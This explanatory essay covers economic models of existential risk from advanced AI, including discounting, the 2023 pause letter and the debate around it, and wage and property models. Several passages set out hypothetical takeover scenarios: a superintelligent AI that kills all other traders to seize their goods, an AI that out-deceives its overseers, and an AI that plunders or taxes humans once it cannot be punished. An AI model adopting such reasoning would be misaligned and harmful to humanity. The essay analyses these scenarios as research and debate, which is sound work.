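# Economic arguments about existential risk from advanced AI

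## How economists think about the end of humanity

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) believe that advanced AI carries such a risk. A small group of economists has examined that belief using the standard economic tools that governments use to decide whether a safer road junction is worth its cost. Most of their models cover only extinction, which is easier to model than a ruined but surviving civilisation.

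The claim about AI has two versions. In one, people misuse the technology. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a data centre full of expert-level AI biochemists that could invent a virus far deadlier than smallpox. In the other, which Jones calls more speculative, people lose control of a system more capable than they are. Gilson (2026) notes in an article on Jones's work that such a system need not be malicious. Official assessments include both versions. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report, lists malicious use and possible loss of control among the risks of general-purpose AI.

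### Utility and chance

Economists represent how well a person's life goes in a given year with a number called utility, which rises with consumption (roughly, what the person spends on goods and services). When the outcome of a choice is uncertain, they calculate its expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Many economic models include a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

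Much of the work on AI uses one particular utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is consumption per person, and γ, the risk-aversion coefficient, determines how fast extra consumption loses value. The constant ū sets the value of being alive at all. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) sets the utility of death to zero. The constant is then necessary whenever γ exceeds 1, because the second term is negative and the formula would rank life below death without ū.

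Suppose average US consumption today is 1 and γ is 2. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption ($250,000 against $40,000), which gives ū = 7 and u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Utility today is therefore 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, a tenfold increase to 6.9, and a thousandfold increase to 6.999. Utility approaches 7 but never reaches it, because 1/c never reaches zero. A coin toss that would either double or halve this person's consumption has an expected utility of 5.75, the average of 6.5 and 5. This is less than 6, so the person refuses the bet even though it would raise expected consumption by a quarter.

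When γ equals exactly 1, the function becomes ū + log c. Each doubling of consumption then adds the same 0.69 to utility, so there is no ceiling. This matters because a ceiling on utility also limits how much any abundance created by AI could be worth. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for appraising British public spending, sets γ at 1.0 and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. At 1.25, the ceiling in the example would be 10 instead of 7, and consumption would have to grow 256-fold to bring utility to 9.

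### Time, hazard and the price of safety

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At the 3.5 per cent a year in the February 2026 guidance, £100 in twenty years' time counts as £50.26 today. Two percentage points of that rate reflect the expectation that people will be richer and will value an extra pound less. Another half a point is for impatience, and the remaining point is an allowance for "catastrophic risk". The University of York (2026) reports that the government has since lowered the headline rate to 3 per cent. For benefits to health and life, the February guidance used only 1.5 per cent, because an extra year of life does not lose its value as incomes rise. Models of extinction likewise discount welfare, not money, at a yearly rate written as ρ.

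The hazard rate, δ, is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If it stays constant, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT). A hazard of 1 per cent a year therefore leaves humanity a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Jones tries values of 1 and 2 per cent and calls them "completely made up". The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes at 1 in 6 over the coming century, equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.18 per cent a year.

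A constant risk of extinction reduces the value of the future in the same way as a higher discount rate, because e^(−ρt) × e^(−δt) = e^(−(ρ+δ)t). The British discount rate includes catastrophic risk for this reason, but the figure it uses, 1 per cent, is a poor guide to extinction. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, find that it combines existential risk with individual mortality and the risk that projects become obsolete, without specifying how much each contributes. If it were all extinction risk, it would imply a 63 per cent chance of extinction within a hundred years. Including the risk in the discount rate also treats it as fixed, whereas the economists who write about AI want to know what people should give up to change it.

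To analyze existential risk, economists need a monetary value for reducing the risk of death. Suppose that each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to escape a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life is each person's payment divided by the reduction in their risk, which here is $10 million. This figure values small changes in risk, not the life of any particular person. Economists writing about AI mostly use $10 million, though the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

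Economists can use the same figure to calculate willingness to pay, the most that people would give up for a given reduction in risk. To avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, a person would pay 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000. That is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States, which Jones puts at around $85,000. The sum is so large because it buys protection for all the years a person has left. Parson (2007) points out in *The Big One* that in consistent models of utility, the value of a statistical life stays constant only for risks below roughly 1 in 1,000. A 1 per cent risk is ten times that level, and people's budgets start to limit what they can pay, so the $100,000 is best treated as a first approximation.

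A society may be willing to pay far more for safety than any one firm would. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, a company might stand to earn $100 million from a product that exposes each of a country's 300 million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. At $10 million per statistical life, the risk costs each person $10, or $3 billion in all. The company's thousand employees bear $10,000 of this. If the managers weigh only the harm to their own staff, they will go ahead.

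All of these calculations require a probability, which may not be available. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where past frequencies or known odds supply the probabilities, from uncertainty, where there is no agreed basis for assigning them. House fires are an example of risk. About 1 house in 300 burns each year, so an insurer knows that covering a $300,000 house against total loss will cost $1,000 a year on average. Extinction is an example of uncertainty, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Parson recounts how, around 2000, physicists tried to bound the chance that a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, would destroy the Earth. Their upper bound was 1 in 500,000 a year, but other assumptions moved it to 1 in 50,000 or to 1 in 500 billion. Expected losses calculated from those last two figures differ by a factor of ten million.

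### Why extinction is not a large recession

The tools come together in a single sum. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture in Tasmania, sets it out in this form:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Read from the right, the formula takes the utility of consumption in each year, discounts it, and adds it up over all future years. E is the expectation, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. The unusual element is S_t, the survival term, which equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 from extinction onwards.

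With the utility function from the earlier example, consumption held at today's level and ρ set at 1 per cent, total welfare is 6 divided by 0.01, or 600. A severe recession that cuts consumption by a fifth for five years lowers annual utility from 6 to 5.75 and removes about 1.2 from the total. A war that halves consumption for ten years removes about 9.5, not counting the deaths it causes. In both cases output recovers, the losses end and the survival term does not change. Immediate extinction removes all 600, so even a 1 per cent chance of it lowers expected welfare by 6, five times the loss from a recession that is certain to happen. Extinction fifty years from now would still remove 364.

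Nobody can learn from human extinction and do better next time. Real-options methods put a value on keeping a choice open. Freeman and Groom, writing about environmental losses, think these methods deal with irreversible events such as extinction better than standard discounting does.

### People now alive and people yet to come

Because the sum runs to infinity, it counts everyone who will ever live. An economist who wants to count only people alive now can end the sum when those people die. The table does this for the same example, assuming a steady population and that people alive today have an average of forty years left to live.

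| Discount rate (ρ) | Welfare of people now alive | Welfare of everyone, for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 104 | 120 |
| 1% | 198 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 235 | 6,000 |

At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, counting future generations adds barely a sixth to what is at stake, while at 0.1 per cent it multiplies the stakes by 25. A high discount rate therefore has much the same effect as leaving future people out. It also has consequences that few would accept. In the Australian Treasury lecture's example, a rate of 5 per cent makes the life of Christopher Columbus outweigh those of all 8 billion people alive today.

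Whether future people should count at all is a question for ethics. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished the total view, on which additional happy lives make the world better, from person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. On a strict person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for those it kills but does not wrong the people who would have been born later, because they never exist. Defenders of the total view find it hard to believe that the loss of all later lives has no moral weight, though Parfit stressed that their view has problems too.

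Economists writing about AI have mostly avoided the dispute. Jones begins with what he calls a selfish calculation, which counts only the remaining lives of people already alive. He then adds a separate term for the welfare of future generations, which his baseline sets to zero. If spending on safety is justified even with that term at zero, the case for it does not depend on the total view, though the recommended amount may be far too low if the total view is right.

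### From asteroids to AI

Economists came to the subject late, partly through *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) by Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor. Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroid strikes, particle-accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. He set aside superintelligent machines, which he thought could not become a threat without decades of scientific advance. He put the cost of extinction by asteroid at $600 trillion by counting 6 billion deaths, doubling that number to account for future lives not lived, and valuing each life at $50,000.

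That price per life was tiny because Posner cut the usual value a hundredfold for probabilities below one in a million. Parson, reviewing the book for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, found none of his reasons for the cut persuasive. He also objected to Posner's main method. Posner divided current spending on a danger by the loss it threatened, and called for more spending if the true probability was much higher than the result. This calculation leaves out what the money can achieve. If no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is nothing, however terrible the outcome. Parson still agreed that all four dangers deserved more thought and effort.

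Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government discounted future welfare at only 0.1 per cent a year, solely to account for the possibility of extinction. Barro (2013), in *Environmental Protection, Rare Disasters, and Discount Rates*, notes that many economists criticised this low rate. He thought a suitable model also needs enough risk aversion and a fat tail, meaning a probability distribution in which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they become worse. Weitzman had begun a 2009 article on catastrophic climate change with Posner's definition of catastrophe, and then presented a theorem about such tails. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck later showed that disasters can reduce welfare far more than the expected loss of consumption suggests, especially when lost lives are included.

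AI became central to this work only in 2023. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, known as the pause letter, asking laboratories to halt their largest experiments for six months. In November Jones published a model that weighs faster growth from AI against the chance of extinction. In 2025 he published his paper on safety spending, and Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner published a study of p(doom), a person's stated probability that advanced AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They focused on transformative AI, meaning systems able to do nearly all economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. The Australian Treasury lecture, which was on the finance ministry's website by May 2026, urged governments to consider how any technology that could end the species affects the hazard rate, as well as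 jobs and growth.

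## What the 2023 pause letter asked and how economists read it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to include every key developer and to be verifiable by outsiders. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

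The pause would have applied only to the few companies able to train larger models. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

The institute complained that these companies were racing to build systems that their makers could not reliably control. It proposed that nobody should develop powerful AI without good reason to be confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and that the larger the possible effects, the stronger that confidence should be. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls this the precautionary principle, which calls for slowing down and learning more when an activity could do irreparable harm. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*,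 cited the same principle in explaining why he signed. A social planner, by contrast, has no fixed standard of proof and would accept some risk of catastrophe if the likely gains were large enough.

The institute expressed its fears in four questions. Two were about information and work: "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" and "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" The other two were existential: "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" and "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

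### Why people signed

The letter gathered 31,810 signatures. Bengio and Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher, had advised on the text. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and, according to Gans, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu.

Signing the letter did not imply a fear of extinction. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, tried to find out what the early signatories believed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The respondents shared a belief that development was moving too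 fast. They worried about misinformation, fraud, weapons, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. They hoped to get the public's attention, hurry regulators and give cautious developers an excuse to slow down.

The sample is small, and people who answer such an email may differ from those who ignore it. But two prominent backers gave similar accounts. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one. Musk told a conference in France that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" (Fortune, 2023).

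Some interviewees came close to economic arguments. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build powerful AI. Benjamin Rosman, a professor in Johannesburg, pointed out that developers usually release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it, but with AI they might have only one attempt. Acemoglu, asked about human extinction in Bocconi University's *The releasing of ChatGPT will be remembered*, denied that it was a serious issue and complained that talk of "killer robots" drew attention away from excessive automation, inequality, monopoly over information and the repression of unions.

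### Jobs and income

Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto used standard economic models to examine the letter's four questions in a talk, *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?*, and in a 2024 article with the same main title in the *Canadian Journal of Economics*. He thinks AI may be a general purpose technology, like the steam engine or computing. Improvements in such a technology encourage other industries to find uses for it, and those uses make further improvement worthwhile. He finds little ambiguity about long-run productivity, which will grow if AI spreads widely.

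He responds "Wrong question!" to the question about jobs. In his models, there will certainly be jobs. Part of the reasoning goes back to William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones expand. Suppose people always want one meal with each hour of nursing, and 100 workers divide evenly between the two. Machines then make food production ten times as productive. Nobody wants more meals without more nursing, so most of the spare cooks become nurses. With 91 of the 100 workers in nursing, the economy produces 82 per cent more of both. Even if meals needed no labour and all 100 workers became nurses, output would only double.

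The example works because machines cannot do nurses' work. Transformative AI could, and people might then still find jobs but at wages too low to live on. Goldfarb therefore separates an employment question (can people find fulfilling ways to spend their time?) from an income question (can society find a stable and fair distribution of income?). If AI raised national output from 100 to 1,000 while workers' share fell from 60 per cent to 5, total wages would drop from 60 to 50 and owners' income would rise from 40 to 950. Such a country could make everyone richer, but only by redistributing income.

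Robin Hanson, another economist, suggests in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that people insure themselves against machines suddenly taking most jobs. The insurance would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of assets that AI makes valuable, such as hardware, energy and land. He thinks that if machines did take most jobs suddenly, most people might starve without such insurance or a great deal of charity.

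Goldfarb finds AI's effect on inequality substantially ambiguous. Acemoglu, his co-author Simon Johnson and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson want researchers to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that Acemoglu repeated this demand when he signed an economists' statement in July 2026. Goldfarb objects that the same technology can automate one worker's job and augment another's. Computers and the internet mostly helped people do their jobs, yet they appear to have increased inequality. A machine that automates a rare and well-paid skill can reduce inequality. Satellite navigation, for instance, replaced the knowledge of experienced taxi drivers and let many more people drive for a living. The effect of AI therefore depends on whose work it automates and whose it makes easier.

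### When nobody can trust a message

Goldfarb thinks the economics of propaganda is more complicated than the popular debate suggests, and notes that little research exists on it. He begins with a "babbling equilibrium", in which listeners ignore all messages because they carry no information, and speakers, knowing they will be ignored, have no reason to make them informative.

Suppose one politician in ten is corrupt, and real footage of bribe-taking surfaces for half of the corrupt ones. Forgery is difficult, so only one politician in a hundred faces a fake. Anyone who sees such a video should put the chance of corruption at about 85 per cent. If forgery becomes free and every politician's enemies post a fake, the same video should leave the viewer's estimate unchanged at 10 per cent. Sensible viewers are not fooled, but they lose a way of finding out the truth, which benefits corrupt politicians.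 One of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees, John Edwards of Aston Business School, similarly feared a world where "no-one can believe anything that is not said face-to-face".

Such a world would create demand for new verification tools, and Goldfarb asks whether they will emerge. A camera might attach a cryptographic signature to each recording, or a newspaper might stake its reputation on having checked one. People should be willing to pay more for verification as fakes become more common, which gives firms a reason to supply it. The Future of Life Institute wanted governments to help by developing systems that trace where content comes from.

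Goldfarb also raises motivated reasoning, or believing what one wants to believe. Verification doesn't help when people prefer the fake. Hanson is less worried, because teams of advertisers and game designers have outmatched individual minds for decades, and people cope by hearing many rival persuaders and trusting others to advise them. His answer depends on some advisers remaining credible, and in a babbling equilibrium none would be. Economists can describe these possibilities with existing theory, but Goldfarb lists which of them will prevail as an open question.

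### The two existential questions

On replacement by nonhuman minds, Goldfarb quotes an argument by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that humans could stay viable because they start out owning some of the scarce resources, provided the law forbids them to transfer these. Economics helps here by defining "replacement" as machines outbidding people for what people need to live. But property law protects people only from being outbid, and offers little protection from a system that has escaped human control and can take resources without buying them. The institute's question about civilisation concerns such a system. Goldfarb's abstract includes conclusions about jobs, productivity and inequality, but none about extinction.

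Hanson also addressed loss of control. He expects many competing organisations to supply AI and to improve it gradually. When a system misbehaves, its maker and its customers suffer most of the harm, so they have good reason to test it. He expects the worst failures to resemble managers stealing from shareholders, or military coups, which usually leave the rest of the world unharmed. Where outsiders might suffer more than the makers, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. He accepts that a coalition of AIs could seize human property and that most people might die as a result. He thinks this is unlikely because fear of punishment, more than altruism, keeps humans from doing the same to one another, and it could restrain machines too.

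Much of this depends on change being gradual and on no system becoming far stronger than its rivals. If one did, threats of punishment would no longer deter it. Liability is also limited, because no court could award damages after human extinction. Tegmark concedes this but supports liability because he expects smaller disasters first, which might lead to a culture of safety.

### The case against a pause

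Critics first objected that a pause would delay the benefits of AI. In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole pointed to earlier detection of strokes and cancers, new treatments for Alzheimer's disease and cheaper energy. Gans agreed that a pause would delay such advances.

The loss from a short delay is easy to estimate with the earlier numerical example, in which utility today is 6 a year and the discount rate is 1 per cent. Suppose AI would raise consumption tenfold, lifting utility to 6.9 a year. Waiting six months would lose half the annual gain of 0.9, or 0.45, while extinction would lose 690. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 1 in 1,500, or by about 1 in 500 if only people now alive count. The required reduction is larger if we also count the patients whom faster medical progress would have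 saved. Even so, if the pause does reduce the risk, lost benefits alone are a weak argument against a six-month delay. Later economists built formal models of that question.

Many critics thought a pause would not work because rivals would carry on. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, quoted in ITIF's *AI's Great "Pause" Debate* (2023), warned against letting China gain an advantage. Will Rinehart of Utah State University made the same point in Marketplace's *Could pausing AI development do more harm than good?* (2023). Orrell and his co-authors recalled that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty banning biological weapons and raced ahead with its own programme.

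The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, asked what kind of proof would allow work to resume. He thought the delay might never end once politicians were involved. Rinehart complained that the signatories wanted safety standards without saying what these should contain, though the institute published policy recommendations five days after his interview.

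Another objection was that the harms were speculative. Hanson preferred to wait until people understood the problems better. Orrell and his co-authors argued that consumer protection, civil rights law and product recalls already covered many of these harms, and that courts and regulators could develop new tools as actual problems arose. Gans wanted fears to rest on more than speculation, but he took irreversible harm seriously. He recommended small experiments to reveal dangers early and ways to make AI adoption easier to undo. Unlike waiting for actual problems, his proposal addresses Rosman's worry about having only one attempt, at least for dangers that show up on a small scale.

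Supporters of the letter gave several answers on China. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed, could not see a strategic use for a better ChatGPT when the existing one played chess badly. That answer has become much less convincing. By September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Tegmark's reply remains more convincing. He argued that China's rulers have their own reasons to fear a system that could overthrow them, and that nationality would not matter if everyone were dead.

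The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but it acknowledged that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than that. A pause long enough to put them in place might also let a rival catch up, and would look much like the open-ended delay that Cowen feared.

The institute also answered that the laboratories would like to pause but felt unable to while competitors continued. A public promise by all the companies may be enough if each prefers a joint pause to a race, but if each would rather keep training while the others stop, promises will fail and someone has to enforce the agreement. As a precedent, the institute cited molecular biologists, who halted recombinant DNA experiments until the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on safety rules, although those scientists did not have billions of dollars of investment depending on who finished first.

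### What became of the request

The laboratories did not pause. The day after the letter became public, Meyer's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had barely responded. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) said work was still "charging ahead", but credited the organisers with making deep fears about AI respectable. By then the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, and Britain was preparing an international summit. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, called the commitments "not nearly up to the task".

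Some companies later promised to pause under certain conditions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that in July 2026 reviewers for the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped such promises. Within weeks, after a series of security incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to slow down, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) reported that by 15 September the heads of leading laboratories had together called for a pause. A week earlier, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had rejected the idea, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the argument that critics had used in 2023.

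## Does economic reasoning make the threat plausible?

Supporters and opponents of a pause argued mostly about whether it would work, but Tyler Cowen made a more basic complaint in May 2023 on the economics podcast EconTalk. According to the host's summary, which Cowen (2023) reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, people who expect AI to destroy mankind need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state against an uncertain danger. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, transcribes the central passage. Cowen had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of "how the world is supposed to end" and concluded that after some twenty years of discussion "there isn’t a single model done". He pointed out that with Covid and climate change, anyone can look at a model, decide whether they like it and compare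 it with data.

One reader of the post built a small simulation in which AI systems become better aligned with human wishes at first, then rapidly worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The reader sent it to Cowen, who reportedly agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. Another reader thought any such model was premature, since nobody knows which technical path leads to general AI or what preferences it would have.

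### A market in which one trader can kill

A blogger took up the challenge in *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*. The model starts from a textbook exchange economy with n consumers and m goods. Consumer i begins with a quantity e_ij of good j, ends up with x_ij, and always prefers more of everything. Given a price p_j for each good, consumers choose the bundle they like best among those they can afford:

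Σ_j p_j x_ij ≤ Σ_j p_j e_ij

Prices settle where markets clear, which means that for every good, total consumption equals the total that consumers brought:

Σ_i x_ij = Σ_i e_ij

In the blogger's model, consumer 1 is a superintelligent AI that makes one extra choice before trading begins. If it sets k = 1, it kills all the other consumers and takes their goods. If it sets k = 0, it trades like everyone else. The blogger's theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone else, and that no other equilibrium gives it higher utility. The proof is that killing the others lets the AI consume all the goods. Trading cannot give it more of any good, so trading cannot make it better off.

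Suppose there are 10 units of energy and 10 of land. The AI starts with 8 of energy and 2 of land, humanity starts with 2 of energy and 8 of land, and each side's utility is the square root of its energy times its land. Without trade, both have a utility of 4. If the AI swaps three units of energy for three of land, both reach 5. If the AI instead kills everyone and takes their resources, it reaches 10, a gain of 6 compared with 1 from trade.

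The blogger concedes that adding the option to kill feels "almost like cheating". Traders in most economic models refrain from murder only because the modeller has not given them the choice. The conclusion also assumes that killing is free and certain to succeed, that the AI has no concern for people, and that people produce nothing. Relaxing one of these assumptions can reverse the result. For example, if an attack succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing, the AI's expected utility from attacking is 10q, and it will prefer to trade unless q is above one half.

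The blogger expects sceptics to object that AI will lack the means, and replies that a system able to run many copies of itself could gain a huge technological lead. Several AIs might restrain one another, but they might also coordinate and divide the gains. Other sceptics will say that designers can choose a safe goal, but the blogger replies that nobody has managed to specify one. An AI that wanted only a limited amount might have no reason to kill, but it would lose out to competitors without such limits. Others will point out that language models do not maximise any utility function. The blogger doubted that this would last, because companies had strong reasons to build agents that pursue goals. Companies have since built such agents.

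This meets about half of Cowen's complaint. The assumptions are now explicit, so a sceptic can name the one to reject. But Cowen asked about a process, and the model explains the motive while assuming the means, which is the part most sceptics doubt. It also makes no prediction that can be checked against data. Cowen's view had not changed by November 2025, when he complained in *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, that "AI doomer types" were still "dropping the ball". He credited one economist with a contribution, and that economist's conclusion was fairly optimistic.

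### Trading with a superior machine

One reader wanted the blogger's model to include production. If people make things that the AI wants, the AI might do better by keeping them alive and trading with them. Economists would expect this even if the AI were better at making everything, because of comparative advantage, the principle that each producer gains by specialising in whatever it can make while giving up the least of other goods.

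Suppose an AI system can make 1,000 computer chips an hour or refine 100 kilograms of zinc, while a person can make one chip an hour or refine 5 kilograms. The AI gives up 10 chips for each kilogram of zinc it refines, and the person gives up a fifth of a chip. At a price of 4 chips per kilogram, the person can refine zinc for an hour and sell it for 20 chips, instead of making one chip. The AI pays 20 chips for zinc that it would need three minutes to refine, and it can make 50 chips in that time. Both are better off, although the AI is 1,000 times as productive as the person at making chips and 20 times as productive at refining zinc.

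The economics blogger Noah Smith uses the principle of comparative advantage in his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* to argue that people could keep well-paid work even if machines surpassed them at every task. His argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, and he thinks computing power is one. However cheap it becomes, he argues, its supply at any moment will be limited, so its owners will put it to its most valuable uses and leave other work to people.

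Land and energy are different, because people need them too. Suppose that growing food for one person takes one plot of land, and that the AI's machines and solar panels cover 240 such plots. Running day and night, the AI makes 24,000 chips a day, or 100 per plot. If its owners want to expand, they will pay up to 100 chips a day in rent for another plot. A person who refines zinc for eight hours earns 160 chips, so they can still afford the plot that grows their food.

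Now suppose that better hardware produces the same output on 48 plots. Each plot is then worth 500 chips a day to the AI's owners, and the rent can rise to that level. The person's 160 chips no longer pay for food. Zinc cannot sell for more than 10 chips per kilogram, because above that price the AI would refine its own. Even at 10 chips per kilogram, the person would earn only 400 chips a day, which is less than the 500-chip rent. The person still has a comparative advantage in zinc, but they refine only 40 kilograms a day, while the AI could refine 50 by using the plot that feeds them.

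Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the general case. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task.) Output Y depends on technology A, labour L, capital K and land W:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is aY/L, where a is labour's share of output, Y is output and L is labour. If machines that can do the same work as people multiply labour by n, and capital also grows by a factor of n while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by n^(−c), where c is land's share of output. With c at 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages, and technology would have to double to offset the fall.

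Epoch AI thinks that innovation could outweigh the downward pressure on wages for many years, and that wages might even rise. Innovation cannot do this for ever, because productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. In past farming societies, hunger reduced the number of workers until wages recovered to subsistence level. Machines remove that floor, because they can keep working as long as their output covers their running costs. Epoch AI guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

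Horses are the usual precedent. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once motor vehicles arrived, their owners found better uses for the stables and the labour of looking after them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* concludes that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level. Smith accepts the danger but doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have hardly changed, so something other than energy must be making computing power expensive. He also expects governments to intervene before people starve. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that AI might take too much land and energy, and he supported laws to prevent this.

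### Living on property

Epoch AI itself points out that low wages need not kill anyone, because people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. The proposal by Korinek and Stiglitz that Goldfarb quoted in response to the pause letter is based on property. It would ban people from transferring the scarce resources they own. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine humans and AI systems competing for these resources. The cost of making more AI falls quickly, while the cost of raising a child does not, so machines gradually bid up the price of land and energy. The human population could then dwindle without a famine, because fewer and fewer people felt able to afford children.

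Under the ban on sales, someone in the example above who owns two plots can grow food on one and rent out the other for 500 chips a day, so rising rents make this person richer. Without the ban, people might sell their land, because they may be less patient than machines and because machines may earn more from the land and so offer more for it. An owner who sold a plot for ten years' rent at the earlier price of 100 chips a day would receive 365,000 chips. At 500 a day, that pays for only two years of food, unless the seller invested the money in something that rose in price as fast as land. Energy requires a different rule because people use it up. They would need a permanent right to a certain flow of it, or an income that kept pace with its price.

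The scheme protects owners, so people who own nothing would first need a share. Korinek and Stiglitz also acknowledge that it works only if superintelligent systems do not cancel human property rights. They compare people facing such systems to a two-year-old trying to assert property rights against adults.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the paper that Cowen passed on, asks what an AI would do if nobody could enforce the law. The AI in this model gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own. While governments can still punish theft, and find it worth the cost, the AI buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can flee to one of these, so it takes only as much as they will tolerate. If there are no rivals, it can take everything at once or tax people every year. Taxing is the better choice when

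δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, s is what it gets in each later year, when people have little reason to produce, and T is the yearly tax. The discount factor δ is the weight the AI gives to next year's zinc relative to this year's. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 50, the AI will tax people rather than take everything if δ is at least 0.56. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might not steal, because people could refuse to produce more than they need until it pays in advance.

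Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI gives little weight to the future. Engineers who hope to make a powerful AI safer by giving it only short-term goals would therefore be giving it more reason to plunder.

The reassurance depends on s being smaller than T, meaning that people produce more for the AI than it could get by using their land itself. Thompson supports this with comparative advantage, but it can fail, as in the zinc example, where a tax of one half on the person's output yields 20 kilograms a day and clearing the plot for machines yields 50. When s exceeds T, no discount factor satisfies the condition, and a patient AI has even more to gain from getting rid of people. One of Thompson's milder outcomes, permanent rule by an AI that taxes people like an autocrat, would avoid extinction but could still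 be an existential catastrophe.

### An AI with its own control problem

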